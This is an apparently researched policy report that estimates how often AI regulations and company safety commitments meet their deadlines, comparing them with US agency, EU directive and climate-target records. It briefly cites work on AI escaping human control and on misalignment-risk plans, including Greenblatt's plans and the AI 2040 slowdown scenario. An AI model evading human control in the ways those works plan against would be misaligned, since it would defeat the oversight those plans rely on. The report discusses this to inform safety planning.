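The institute's July 2026 index assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas, based on public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five areas, despite the criticism of its new policy. OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C- for "existential safety", which covers plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing human extinction.

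The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their pause pledges, some of them citing what competitors might do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies justify, since they still require some safeguards and risk assessments.

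The institute campaigns on the issues it grades, and some of its reviewers also lead advocacy groups. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised Anthropic in November for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Tegmark also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. The finding on pause pledges is easier to trust than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

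The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model. It also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks include promises to hold back dangerous models. The four weakened pledges therefore don't show that every company has weakened its promise.

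## Why do deadlines slip, and is AI worse than other fields?

AI commitments slip about as often as commitments in other fields where governments set ambitious dates. US agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set for their rules between 1995 and 2014, and EU countries are often late in writing EU directives into national law. Most of the causes are ordinary too, such as unrealistic dates, unfinished technical work and no penalty for being late.

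### US agencies and Congress's deadlines

Congress often passes laws telling agencies to write detailed rules, and sometimes it sets a deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that such deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. According to figures from the study quoted in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies finished these an average of 386 days late, or 508 days for the more significant actions.

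*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, has the largest count. It found that agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 deadlines. The rate was above 70% in 2000 but below 35% in 2011, when many deadlines fell due under two very large laws, one on health insurance and one on banking. Even 47.4% is probably too high, because Atherley relied on dates the agencies reported themselves, counted temporary rules as final and resolved unclear dates in the agency's favour.

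GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005) reached a much lower figure by checking every deadline in three parts of a single law. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 338 tasks due before April 2005. The EPA finished 37 of them on time (11%) and 256 late, and had not finished the other 45. Yet Atherley gives the EPA a rate of 64.5%, the best of the ten agencies with the most deadlines. The two counts cover different years and laws, but the gap shows how much a base rate can depend on which deadlines someone counts.

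The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation after the banking crisis, required about 400 rules. By the end of 2011, the deadlines for 200 rules had passed and regulators had finished 51 of them, or 25.5%, according to Davis Polk, a law firm, as cited in ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012). The share of rules finished among those with past deadlines was 38.5% in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and 54.6% in its *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014).

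The last figure, from 2014, shows that regulators still owed 127 of the 280 rules that had fallen due. It is not an on-time rate. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes the firm's definition, under which a "missed" rule is one that was due and is still not final on the day of the report. A rule that regulators finished two years late therefore moves from "missed" to "met". The 25.5% figure is the closest to an on-time rate, and it is a maximum for those 200 deadlines.

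Some required rules are never issued. *From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) traced 390 laws, passed between 1947 and 1987, that let the Interior Department write rules. Of the 72 that ordered it to do so, 45 (63%) had led to at least one final rule, compared with 36% of the laws that only permitted rules. The study allowed at least three years for a proposal to appear. Among mandatory laws passed by 1980, which had at least ten years, the share rose only to 67%, so about a third had still produced no final rule. The study covers only one department, which may have responded in less formal ways, but it is the best available measure of non-delivery.

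### Late directives in the European Union

An EU directive sets a goal and a deadline for member states to pass national laws that achieve the goal. The AI Act mostly avoids this step because it is a regulation and applies directly, but it still depends on member states to set up authorities and regulatory sandboxes.

The European Commission's scoreboard for the EU's single market shows that in December 2025 the average member state was overdue on 1.1% of 1,022 directives, but most of those directives had fallen due years earlier. For the seven with deadlines between September and November 2025, 117 of 189 national notifications (61.9%) were missing. Across all overdue directives, the average delay so far was 9.7 months.

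Older research also found that lateness was common. Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite one study in which the Netherlands was late on 58% of directives adopted between 1995 and 1998, and another in which more than 75% of Italian measures were late, by two years on average. The record on some current directives is worse. Member states had until 21 May 2025 to transpose the EU's latest renewable energy directive, but only four of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Cullen International's *Transposition status of key EU environmental directives* (2026).

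### Rules that were postponed, and one that held

The closest parallels to the AI Act are rules that governments adopted and then postponed before they applied. The ratios below are calculated from the date each rule entered into force, except for the Basel rules, where they are calculated from the date of the international agreement.

| Rule | First date | Later date | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
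| EU medical devices regulation | May 2020 | May 2021 | 1.33 |
| Same regulation, devices with older certificates | May 2024 | December 2027 or 2028 | 1.5 or 1.7 |
| EU deforestation regulation, larger companies | December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.3 |
| Final Basel III bank capital rules, in the EU | January 2022 | January 2025 for most | 1.7 |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Unchanged | 1 |

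The medical devices regulation tightened the testing of products such as implants. The EU first postponed it because of the pandemic, then gave older devices more time because too few approved testing bodies were available to recertify them and hospitals risked shortages. The deforestation regulation bans goods such as coffee, beef and timber from the EU market if they come from recently cleared land. Legislators delayed it by a year after companies and exporting countries said they weren't ready. A year later they delayed it again, after the Commission warned that its computer system might not handle the load.

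Bank supervisors from the main financial centres agreed the final Basel III rules in December 2017. They too allowed an extra year because of the pandemic, but individual governments then took longer. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks, because the United States had not finished its own version and European banks feared a disadvantage.

The GDPR entered into force in May 2016 and applied on 25 May 2018 as planned, although it was broad, it affected almost every organisation in Europe, and companies had lobbied hard over it before adoption. It had advantages that the high-risk part of the AI Act lacked. It replaced a directive from 1995, so data protection authorities already existed and companies already had many of the duties, and no technical standard had to be ready first.

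Enforcement of the GDPR was slower. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, but Ireland, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, first fined one of them in a cross-border case in December 2020. A planner who correctly predicted when the GDPR would apply would still have waited two and a half years for that Irish fine.

### Do companies in other industries keep their pledges?

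Climate targets give the best comparison, because many companies set one for the same year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. About 9% missed their target and 31% stopped mentioning it, which leaves about 60% that reported success. The companies that missed their targets drew little press attention.

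At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and nine of the original 16 (56%) had finished one by the deadline. That is close to the 60% success rate for corporate emissions targets, though the tasks were very different. Companies chose their own emissions targets, so some were probably easy, and the pandemic cut emissions in 2020 without any effort from them. Publishing a document is also much cheaper than changing a factory, so the AI companies arguably had less excuse for missing their deadline.

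### What makes dates slip

Many dates are unrealistic from the start. Atherley notes that Congress often demands action within two years, although agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days just to turn a proposed rule into a final one. At the Interior Department, the median wait between a law and the proposed rule was 19 months, so a safer allowance for both stages would have been about three years. Wu suggests that Congress sometimes sets short deadlines for political reasons, particularly after a crisis. Dodd-Frank also bunched its deadlines, and InvestmentNews reported that regulators were on course to have missed 105 of them in three weeks. In AI, the Commission allowed 23 months for standards on high-risk systems, and the first standard took 38.

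A realistic deadline can still be missed if something else has to be ready first. Testing bodies delayed the medical devices regulation, and missing standards delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models started on time without any standards in place.

Agencies may also lack the money or staff to meet a deadline. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide on a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly failed to fund the work. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) reports that by 2012 the Energy Department, which had applied for the licence, had about $25 million left for a process that cost it $14 million a month. The EPA told GAO that lawsuits over its earlier rules took up staff it needed for new ones. In Europe, *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union* (Haag,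 Hurka and Kaplaner, 2024) studied about 1,000 directives and found that complex ones were implemented less well, while countries with more administrative capacity coped better. Limited capacity may explain why some member states named their AI authorities late, but it can't explain why Colorado's legislature changed its law.

Lobbying probably explains more of what happened in Colorado. Companies may not know whether a law will pass or what it will cost them until it is adopted, and they can then keep asking for changes until it applies. The people the law would protect are usually more numerous but less organised, and many don't know it exists. Lobbying is hard to separate from late preparation, however, because a missing standard is also the lobbyists' best argument. The political climate matters too. In October 2025, a month before it proposed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties,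 the Commission wrote in *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025) that its drive to simplify EU rules had gained momentum. The second deforestation delay came that December, so AI was not singled out.

A change of government can undo work that is on schedule. On Donald Trump's first day in office in 2017, his chief of staff told agencies to postpone by 60 days any published rules that had not yet taken effect. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers US laws from 1995 to 2014, found that Congress sets more rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. It attributes this to the party wanting to lock in its policies before it loses power. If so, some deadlines are short because the lawmakers who set them expect to lose power.

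Vague wording makes it easier to do nothing. The Interior Department wrote rules far more often when a law used words such as "shall" than when it used "may". The AI companies' promises to the White House were often even vaguer. Clear wording does not guarantee that a deadline is met, though. The AI Act set an exact date for guidelines on high-risk systems, and the Commission missed it.

Deadlines can slip in any field when a rule costs money and competitors can avoid it. Outside AI, the EU delayed the trading part of the Basel rules for this reason. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI similarly added conditions about competitors to their safety policies. Competition matters much less for purely domestic tasks. The US Commerce Department, for example, had no foreign rival to worry about when it failed to publish its list of state AI laws.

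The best-supported explanation for why deadlines slip is that missing them carries no penalty. Atherley also counted just under 600 deadlines set by courts, and agencies met nearly 80% of them. One concerned hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound that some industrial workers inhale. A union and a campaign group asked the US workplace safety agency for a rule in 1993, and their first lawsuit over the delay failed. A second succeeded in 2002, and the agency then met both dates the parties had agreed on, in 2004 for the proposal and 2006 for the final rule.

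Most court deadlines fell on two agencies, the EPA and the Interior Department, which also met Congress's deadlines more often than average. This explains only some of the difference, because the EPA itself met nearly 90% of its court deadlines and 64.5% of Congress's. Court deadlines may also be more realistic, because judges often set them after hearing what the agency can manage, and by then much of the work may be done. The chromium dates were negotiated this way, so it is unclear how much of the success came from fear of the court.

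Suing over a missed deadline is also less reliable than it sounds. When an agency misses a date in a statute, some courts automatically order it to act, while others weigh several factors first, according to Sylvester (2024). Courts generally can't enforce a deadline in an executive order, as Mastrodimos explains. Agencies still completed most of the early tasks in Biden's AI order, perhaps because the White House kept a public list. While it lasts, close attention from senior officials may therefore work almost as well as court enforcement.

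Penalties have limits too. Wu argues that they work best on an agency that is avoiding its duty, whereas an understaffed agency will meet the deadline by taking people off other work. Wu would instead reward agencies that finish on time by having courts review their rules less strictly, but admits that agencies might then make worse choices. Gersen and O'Connell argue that deadlines in general can lead agencies to skip public consultation or make poorer decisions.

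### What commitments that held had in common

The clearest pattern in AI is a short wait between adoption and application. Sixteen AI duties have both a known planned wait and a known outcome, with the wait measured from entry into force for the EU's duties and from publication for South Korea's.

| Planned interval | Duties | Applied on time and not weakened |
|---|---|---|
| A year or less | 11 | 9 |
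| More than a year | 5 | 1 |

The short group contains the EU's bans, its literacy duty and its duties on general-purpose models; California's SB 53, Texas's AI law and New York's RAISE Act; South Korea's duties; and four Chinese rules. Only the literacy duty and the RAISE Act slipped, so nine of 11 held. Without China, five of seven did. In the long group, the EU's general transparency duties held, but its duties on listed high-risk systems, its marking rule for existing content generators, Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 942 all slipped.

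Narrow duties also held up well, but they often had short intervals, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered. Four cases help to separate the two. SB 942 and the EU's marking rule were narrow with long intervals, and both slipped. South Korea's law was broad with a short interval, and its duties held, although the government suspended the fines. These three cases suggest that the short interval mattered more. The EU's transparency duties were fairly narrow and held after two years, which suggests that narrowness mattered more. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and neither feature explains the GDPR, which was broad, had a long interval and still held.

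A larger sample, from the Clean Air Act, gives some support to the idea that deadlines are easier to meet when a programme is narrow. The EPA met 8 of 26 deadlines (31%) in the acid rain programme, which dealt mainly with power plants, and 13 of 229 (6%) in the hazardous air pollutants programme, which covered 174 categories of source across many industries. Even so, the EPA missed more than two-thirds of the acid rain deadlines.

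There is less evidence that a commitment holds when it isn't waiting for a standard. Two cases support this and two count against it. China published its labelling standard together with the labelling rule, and the rule started on time. The EU's high-risk duties had no standards ready and slipped. But the EU's duties on general-purpose models held without a standard, and Colorado's law slipped although it did not depend on one.

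Giving the job to a single body may help if the job is small. The US Justice Department set up its task force on state AI laws a day early. Kosar (2015), in *Federal Agencies Missed 1,400 Regulatory Deadlines*, praises the Postal Regulatory Commission for designing a new system of postage prices well before its 18-month deadline. But the European Commission was late with its high-risk guidelines, and the Commerce Department with its list of state laws, although each had sole responsibility. With two cases for and two against, a planner should put little weight on having a single body in charge when considered alone.

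### Is AI worse?

AI governance commitments seem to miss their deadlines about as often as commitments in other fields. The table compares the share of commitments met on time or, for emissions targets, the share reported as met.

| Record | Number | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| US statutory deadlines, 1995–2014 | 2,684 | 47% |
| Clean Air Act tasks due by April 2005 | 338 | 11% |
| Dodd-Frank rules due by the end of 2011 | 200 | At most 26% |
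| Seven newest EU single market directives, 2025 | 189 | 38% |
| Corporate emissions targets for 2020 | 1,041 | About 60% |
| EU AI Act | 13 | 31% |
| US state AI laws | 7 | 57% |
| AI commitments in other countries and at summits | 11 | 55% |
| Safety frameworks promised at Seoul | 16 | 56% |

All four AI figures fall within the range of the others. The EU AI Act has the lowest, but thirteen commitments are too few to show that it is worse than an ordinary law. Suppose each had the same 47.4% chance of being met as a US statutory deadline. The chance of meeting four or fewer would then be

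$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{13}{k}(0.474)^k(0.526)^{13-k}\approx 0.18$$

or about one in six. In reality the commitments depended on each other, which makes a cluster of failures more likely still. The state figure is probably too low, because it covers mostly prominent laws.

AI delays are also about as long as those in other fields. The EU postponed its listed high-risk duties by 487 days, close to the average of 508 days for significant actions by US agencies. Those duties have a schedule ratio of 1.67, about the same as the Basel rules, and Colorado's AI law has a ratio of 1.53, similar to that for older medical devices. The deforestation regulation slipped further than either AI law.

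It is harder to say whether AI rules are weakened more than rules in other fields. None of the larger counts measures weakening, and Yackee and Yackee did not assess whether the Interior Department's rules matched what Congress wanted. Colorado removed its main duties before they applied, and four leading AI companies weakened their promises to pause, but there is no comparable count of how often other legislatures or industries do the same.

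An ordinary delay may still do more harm in AI, because the technology changes faster. When the EPA issued an emissions standard two years late, the factories it covered had changed little. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in fifteen months, less time than the EU's delay to its duties for high-risk AI systems.

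## What base rates does the record support?

The record supports a separate base rate for each kind of commitment. Binding AI rules due to take effect within a year of adoption have usually started on time and without being weakened. Rules with longer timetables usually haven't. The EU was late with all six of the main standards, documents and bodies meant to support its AI Act. Companies have met a little over half of the dated promises counted here, but all four leading developers that promised to hold back dangerous models have weakened or withdrawn that promise.

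### The combined record

The table scores each commitment against its first adopted text and date. Some commitments were both delayed and diluted, so the outcomes in a row can add up to more than the number due.

| Kind of commitment | Due | On time and intact | Delayed | Diluted | Not delivered | Reversed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act rules | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
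| US state AI laws | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules in China and South Korea | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EU standards, guidance and authorities | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks in Trump's December 2025 order | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other government and summit promises | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety frameworks promised at Seoul | 16 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's safety roadmap | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | At least 2 |
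| Company promises to pause | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The EU rules that slipped were the AI literacy duty, the marking rule for existing content generators and the duties on listed high-risk uses. The state laws that slipped were Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 942 and New York's RAISE Act. South Korea postponed only its fines. The row on EU support covers the standards, the Code of Practice, the national authorities, the high-risk guidelines, the monitoring template and the sandboxes. The row on other government and summit promises covers Britain's consultation, Canada's strategy, the French summit, the scientific report and the shared risk thresholds. The promises to pause had no dates, so their row shows only whether the original wording survived.

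Two smaller EU cases would change the table slightly. The new ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent started as planned on 2 December 2026, so including it would mean five of the EU's eight rules started on time. The EU's database of high-risk systems appears to have slipped to the second half of 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, although the separate article requiring companies to register may still have applied from August 2026. Including the database would mean none of the EU's seven pieces of supporting work were on time.

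### Why the rows should stay separate

The rows add up to 27 of 60, or 45%. That figure is of little use to a planner because it weights a law that binds thousands of employers the same as one company's plan for a security test.

Adding larger studies would make this worse, because they would dominate the pooled rate. The study of the White House commitments produced 480 scores, about 53% of them positive, and including them would make the pooled rate 52%. Even if all four of the EU rules that held had failed, that rate would be less than one percentage point lower.

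The numbers also measure different things. Those for laws measure whether a law applied on its date, those for companies measure what the company disclosed, and those for agency tasks measure what outsiders could verify. For the tasks due in the first 90 days of Biden's AI order, Stanford HAI fully verified 11 of 21 (52%) but found progress on 19 (90%). The 52% figure suits a planner who needs finished work, and the 90% figure suits one who wants to know whether agencies were ignoring the order. The table leaves out that order because the published counts don't show which tasks were late.

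Trump's AI Action Plan sets hardly any dates, so progress is an even looser test of it. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and reports progress on most of them, but describes tangible delivery in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports as ongoing. These findings support an estimate of how much activity the plan has caused, but not of how often it delivers on time.

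The base rate also depends on what counts as one commitment. The table lists EU member states' designation of national authorities as one late commitment, but it could be counted as 27. Forkast reports that nine of the 27 states (33%) had fully designated their authorities by June 2026, ten months after the deadline.

Compliance can also vary widely among organizations with the same duty. US agencies had to publish plans for complying with the 2024 guidance on their use of AI. Stanford RegLab found that 19 of the 24 largest agencies (79%) did so by the deadline. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* reports that only three of 11 other large independent agencies (27%) met it, and that three more published within weeks. The combined on-time rate of 63% understates compliance in the first group and overstates it in the second.

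Some delays could arguably be counted as dilution. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Tech Policy Press that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might remain outside the law "indefinitely" (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Counting this exemption for existing systems as dilution would raise the number of diluted EU rules from one to two.

### Estimating from a handful of cases

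A raw percentage from a few cases can suggest far more certainty than the evidence supports. If a government misses three deadlines out of three, its raw success rate is 0%, but three misses don't show that it will never meet one.

The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, corrects for this. It assumes that before seeing any cases, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each case then makes some rates more plausible than others. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the average of all possible rates, weighted by how plausible each has become, is

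$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. A record of 0 of 3 becomes 1/5, or 20%. A record of 11 of 21 becomes 12/23, or 52%, which matches the raw rate after rounding because two extra cases have little effect on a record of 21.

The same calculation gives an 80% range, with a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is below it and the same chance that it is above. The range is 3% to 44% for 0 of 3, and 39% to 65% for 11 of 21.

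The rule, applied to the combined table, gives an estimate of 56% for the EU's rules, with a range of 34% to 76%. State laws have the same record and so the same estimate. The estimate for the Chinese and South Korean rules is 75% (55% to 92%). That range overlaps a good deal with the other two, so the table does not show that Asian governments are more punctual. The estimate for the EU's supporting work is 13% (1% to 28%), clearly lower than for its rules.

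These ranges cover only the uncertainty from having few cases. They assume that the cases are a fair sample and that each was decided independently, and neither assumption is true here.

### Which way the sample leans

This record probably overstates slippage, because it draws partly on news reports and law firms' alerts, which cover missed deadlines more than met ones. It also leans towards famous laws, which attract the most lobbying. *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) reports that by early October 2024, states had enacted 90 of the 694 AI bills MultiState was tracking that year. The table includes only two laws from 2024, Colorado's and California's, and both slipped. If the other 88 all started on time and intact, the slippage rate for that year's laws would be 2%, compared with 100% in the table. The true rate is probably higher than 2%, since a judge had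 already blocked enforcement of one of the new laws, on political deepfakes, but it may well be far below the 43% for the seven state laws in the table.

Public evidence also makes governments look worse than they are, because outsiders can't see work that agencies finish quietly. GAO, which can question agencies directly, examined 13 of the Biden order's management requirements that were due by March 2024 and found all 13 fully implemented as of June, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. This is not a 100% on-time rate, because some may have been finished late and GAO chose which requirements to examine. Still, it suggests that many of the tasks Stanford couldn't verify were done. Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Anthropic grades its own roadmap, and its bioweapon classifiers were off in some exchanges for 11 months without anyone outside the company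 knowing.

Leaving out undecided cases probably makes the record look better than it will eventually be. Commitments with short timetables fall due first, and they have been kept much more often than those with long ones. Many of the undecided cases have long timetables, such as the outside audits that Illinois requires from 2028. One has effectively slipped already, because legislators have moved the EU's duties on high-risk systems in products from 2027 to 2028.

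Shared causes mainly make the ranges too narrow. The Digital Omnibus, a single law, accounts for five of the EU's nine slipped commitments. The other four, including the late standards and guidelines, helped bring about that law. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's lateness played a key role in speeding up the Omnibus. It also reports that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing.

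Statisticians adjust for such links by calculating an effective number of cases. If ρ is the average correlation between outcomes, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for cases that always succeed or fail together, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If ρ were, for illustration, 0.5 for the six pieces of EU supporting work, they would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent cases. The rule of succession would then give 27% instead of 13%, and the top of the range would rise from 28% to 57%.

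### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of AI regulation offer another check, because people made them before knowing the outcome. Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine their users' probabilities, while Manifold is a play-money prediction market.

Four European questions have both a recorded forecast and an outcome. Two are from Metaculus. *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) was about a vote due within days, and *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was about the Act's content. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) had a deadline of 25 May 2024, and Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency* was about a body to oversee the Act.

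Two questions about American policy can also be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* covers whether Congress would regulate AI before 2026, and Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* covers California's vetoed safety bill.

The *Brier score* in the table is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

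| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Parliament endorses its position by mid-June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| EU announces a new oversight body before 2025 | 32% | Yes | 0.46 |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| US law regulating AI before 2026 | 1% | No | 0.00 |

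The average is 0.11, or 0.04 without the question on the oversight body, which had only five traders. The forecasters did well, but they had the advantage of answering late. Metaculus' *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) has the same limitation. Its final median forecast was 30 May 2024, with the middle half of the distribution between 22 April and 27 July, and the Act passed on 21 May. The median was only nine days off, but that shows little about what anyone could have foreseen when the question opened in December 2021.

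Small differences in a question's wording can change its answer. The RAND question covered only binding rules aimed specifically at AI systems or their development, and its background note excluded the Take It Down Act. As of January, that act was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), so a question about "any AI law" in 2025 would have had the opposite answer.

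A base rate can mislead when the reference class is too broad, as the SB 1047 question shows. In a forum discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, participants weighed a general veto rate of 15% against market odds of about 50%. Newsom vetoed the bill, so a forecast of 15% would have received a Brier score of 0.72, far worse than the market's. The general rate presumably includes many uncontroversial bills, whereas SB 1047 was among the most disputed of the year.

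None of the six scored questions covered what a planner most needs to know, whether a date already in law would hold. Lawyers and standards experts gave useful warnings about the EU's high-risk duties. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) said in June 2025, almost 14 months before the deadline, that Poland had reportedly proposed moving the Act's dates while it held the Council presidency. Adam Leon Smith wrote in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that many of the people working on the standards were not surprised that they were late.

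Other Manifold questions remain open. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave a 24% chance of a federal law overriding state AI rules, down from 38% in an earlier snapshot. No such law had passed by early December. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* put the chance of a new federal safety requirement on AI companies in 2026 at 26%, counting executive orders as well as laws. Manifold traders gave a 63% chance of an EU enforcement action against a frontier lab in 2026. That outcome could also depend on the question's wording, because a formal request for information would count as enforcement, and the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

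### Estimates for each kind of commitment

The last column below gives our estimates of the chance that a new commitment will be met on time and intact. We started from the rule of succession and adjusted by judgment for the biases above. For binding rules, the record is a count of 16 duties grouped by the planned wait between adoption and application, which separated successes from failures better than jurisdiction did.

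| Kind of commitment | Record | Rule of succession (80% range) | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule due within a year | 9 of 11 | 77% (61–90%) | 60–85% |
| Binding rule due later than that | 1 of 5 | 29% (9–51%) | 20–50% |
| Standards, guidance and new authorities | 0 of 6 | 13% (1–28%) | 5–35% |
| Task for a US agency, Biden order | 49 of 69 | 70% (63–77%) | 50–80% |
| Task for a US agency, Trump's 2025 order | 1 of 4 | 33% (11–58%) | 20–55% |
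| Other government and summit promises | 1 of 5 | 29% (9–51%) | 15–50% |
| Company promise to publish by a date | 9 of 16 | 56% (41–70%) | 45–70% |
| Company promise to pause | 0 of 4 | 17% (2–37%) | 5–40% |

The two agency rows apply to tasks like those in each order. Biden's order consisted largely of administrative work, while most of the tasks in Trump's required legal arguments against state laws. The estimate for promises to pause is the chance that the wording lasts about two years. No row gives the chance that a promised law passes.

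Tracing what happened to all 90 state laws from 2024 would change the estimates for binding rules most. If 18 of a random 20 started on time and intact, the rule of succession would give 86% for ordinary state laws, and the figures above would apply only to contested ones. Leaving China out lowers the short-timetable record to five of seven and the calculated rate to 67%, which is why that estimate starts at 60%.

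For standards and guidance, the estimate extends above the calculated range because the EU's six failures were linked. It doesn't go higher because governments are often late with such work in other fields too. The Commission has a new deadline of August 2027 to specify where product laws already give enough protection to limit some AI Act duties. Meeting it would bring the record to one deadline met out of seven and raise the calculated rate to 22%.

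A GAO audit of Trump's order, with access to internal records, would help show whether the unpublished work was finished. The company estimates depend on a few firms. Microsoft and Amazon also promised to hold back dangerous models, and if both promises turn out to be intact, the record would be two of six and the calculated rate 38%. A company that stopped work on a valuable model for a long time, with rivals close behind, would be stronger evidence than either promise.

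## What should a safety plan assume about regulation?

A safety plan should assume that a demanding AI law with a long timetable will take about one and a half times as long as scheduled to take effect, and that legislators may weaken it before then. Planners can rely more on simple duties that start within a year. A plan that needs a law, technical standards and an active regulator at the same time should have a fallback and a date for switching to it.

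### The planner's test

A rule reduces a risk from AI only if it takes effect without being weakened, and a regulator enforces it, before the capability that creates the risk arrives. A law that requires tests for help with biological weapons from 2029 can't stop the release of a dangerous model in 2028. If the law exempts models already on sale, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, it may never cover that model.

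Many strategies for making AI safe depend on rules that pass this test. Licensing, where a government must approve a model before its release, needs a law and a regulator able to judge the model. Mandatory testing needs agreed test methods. Incident reporting can start with less preparation, but somebody has to define an incident. A legally backed pause needs a threshold for stopping and the power to enforce it, probably in several countries. Some company policies also depend on government action. Anthropic, for example, postponed its most expensive safeguards to a time when it hoped governments would help.

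Some published plans openly assume that governments will act. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The plan calls for a deal between all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the scenario, told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". That assumption is fair because the project presents the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, but a planner who adopts it has to estimate separately how likely governments are to follow it.

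Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they need. Strong international cooperation would give developers about ten years for safety work, and action by the US government alone would give them one to three years. A leading company acting without government help would have two to nine months, the length of its lead over rivals. With almost no support, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power. On this view, some safety work is still possible if a law fails, but the time for it falls from years to months.

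OpenAI also says it needs governments. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough", and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The company had already proposed, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), that CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release.

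In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined what each provision of that blueprint would need to work. The most important duties rely on things that don't exist yet, including agreed ways to measure loss of control and a supply of certified auditors. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all use the term. Even if Congress passed the whole proposal next year, the parts that reduce risk could take several more years to start working.

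### A law planned for two years

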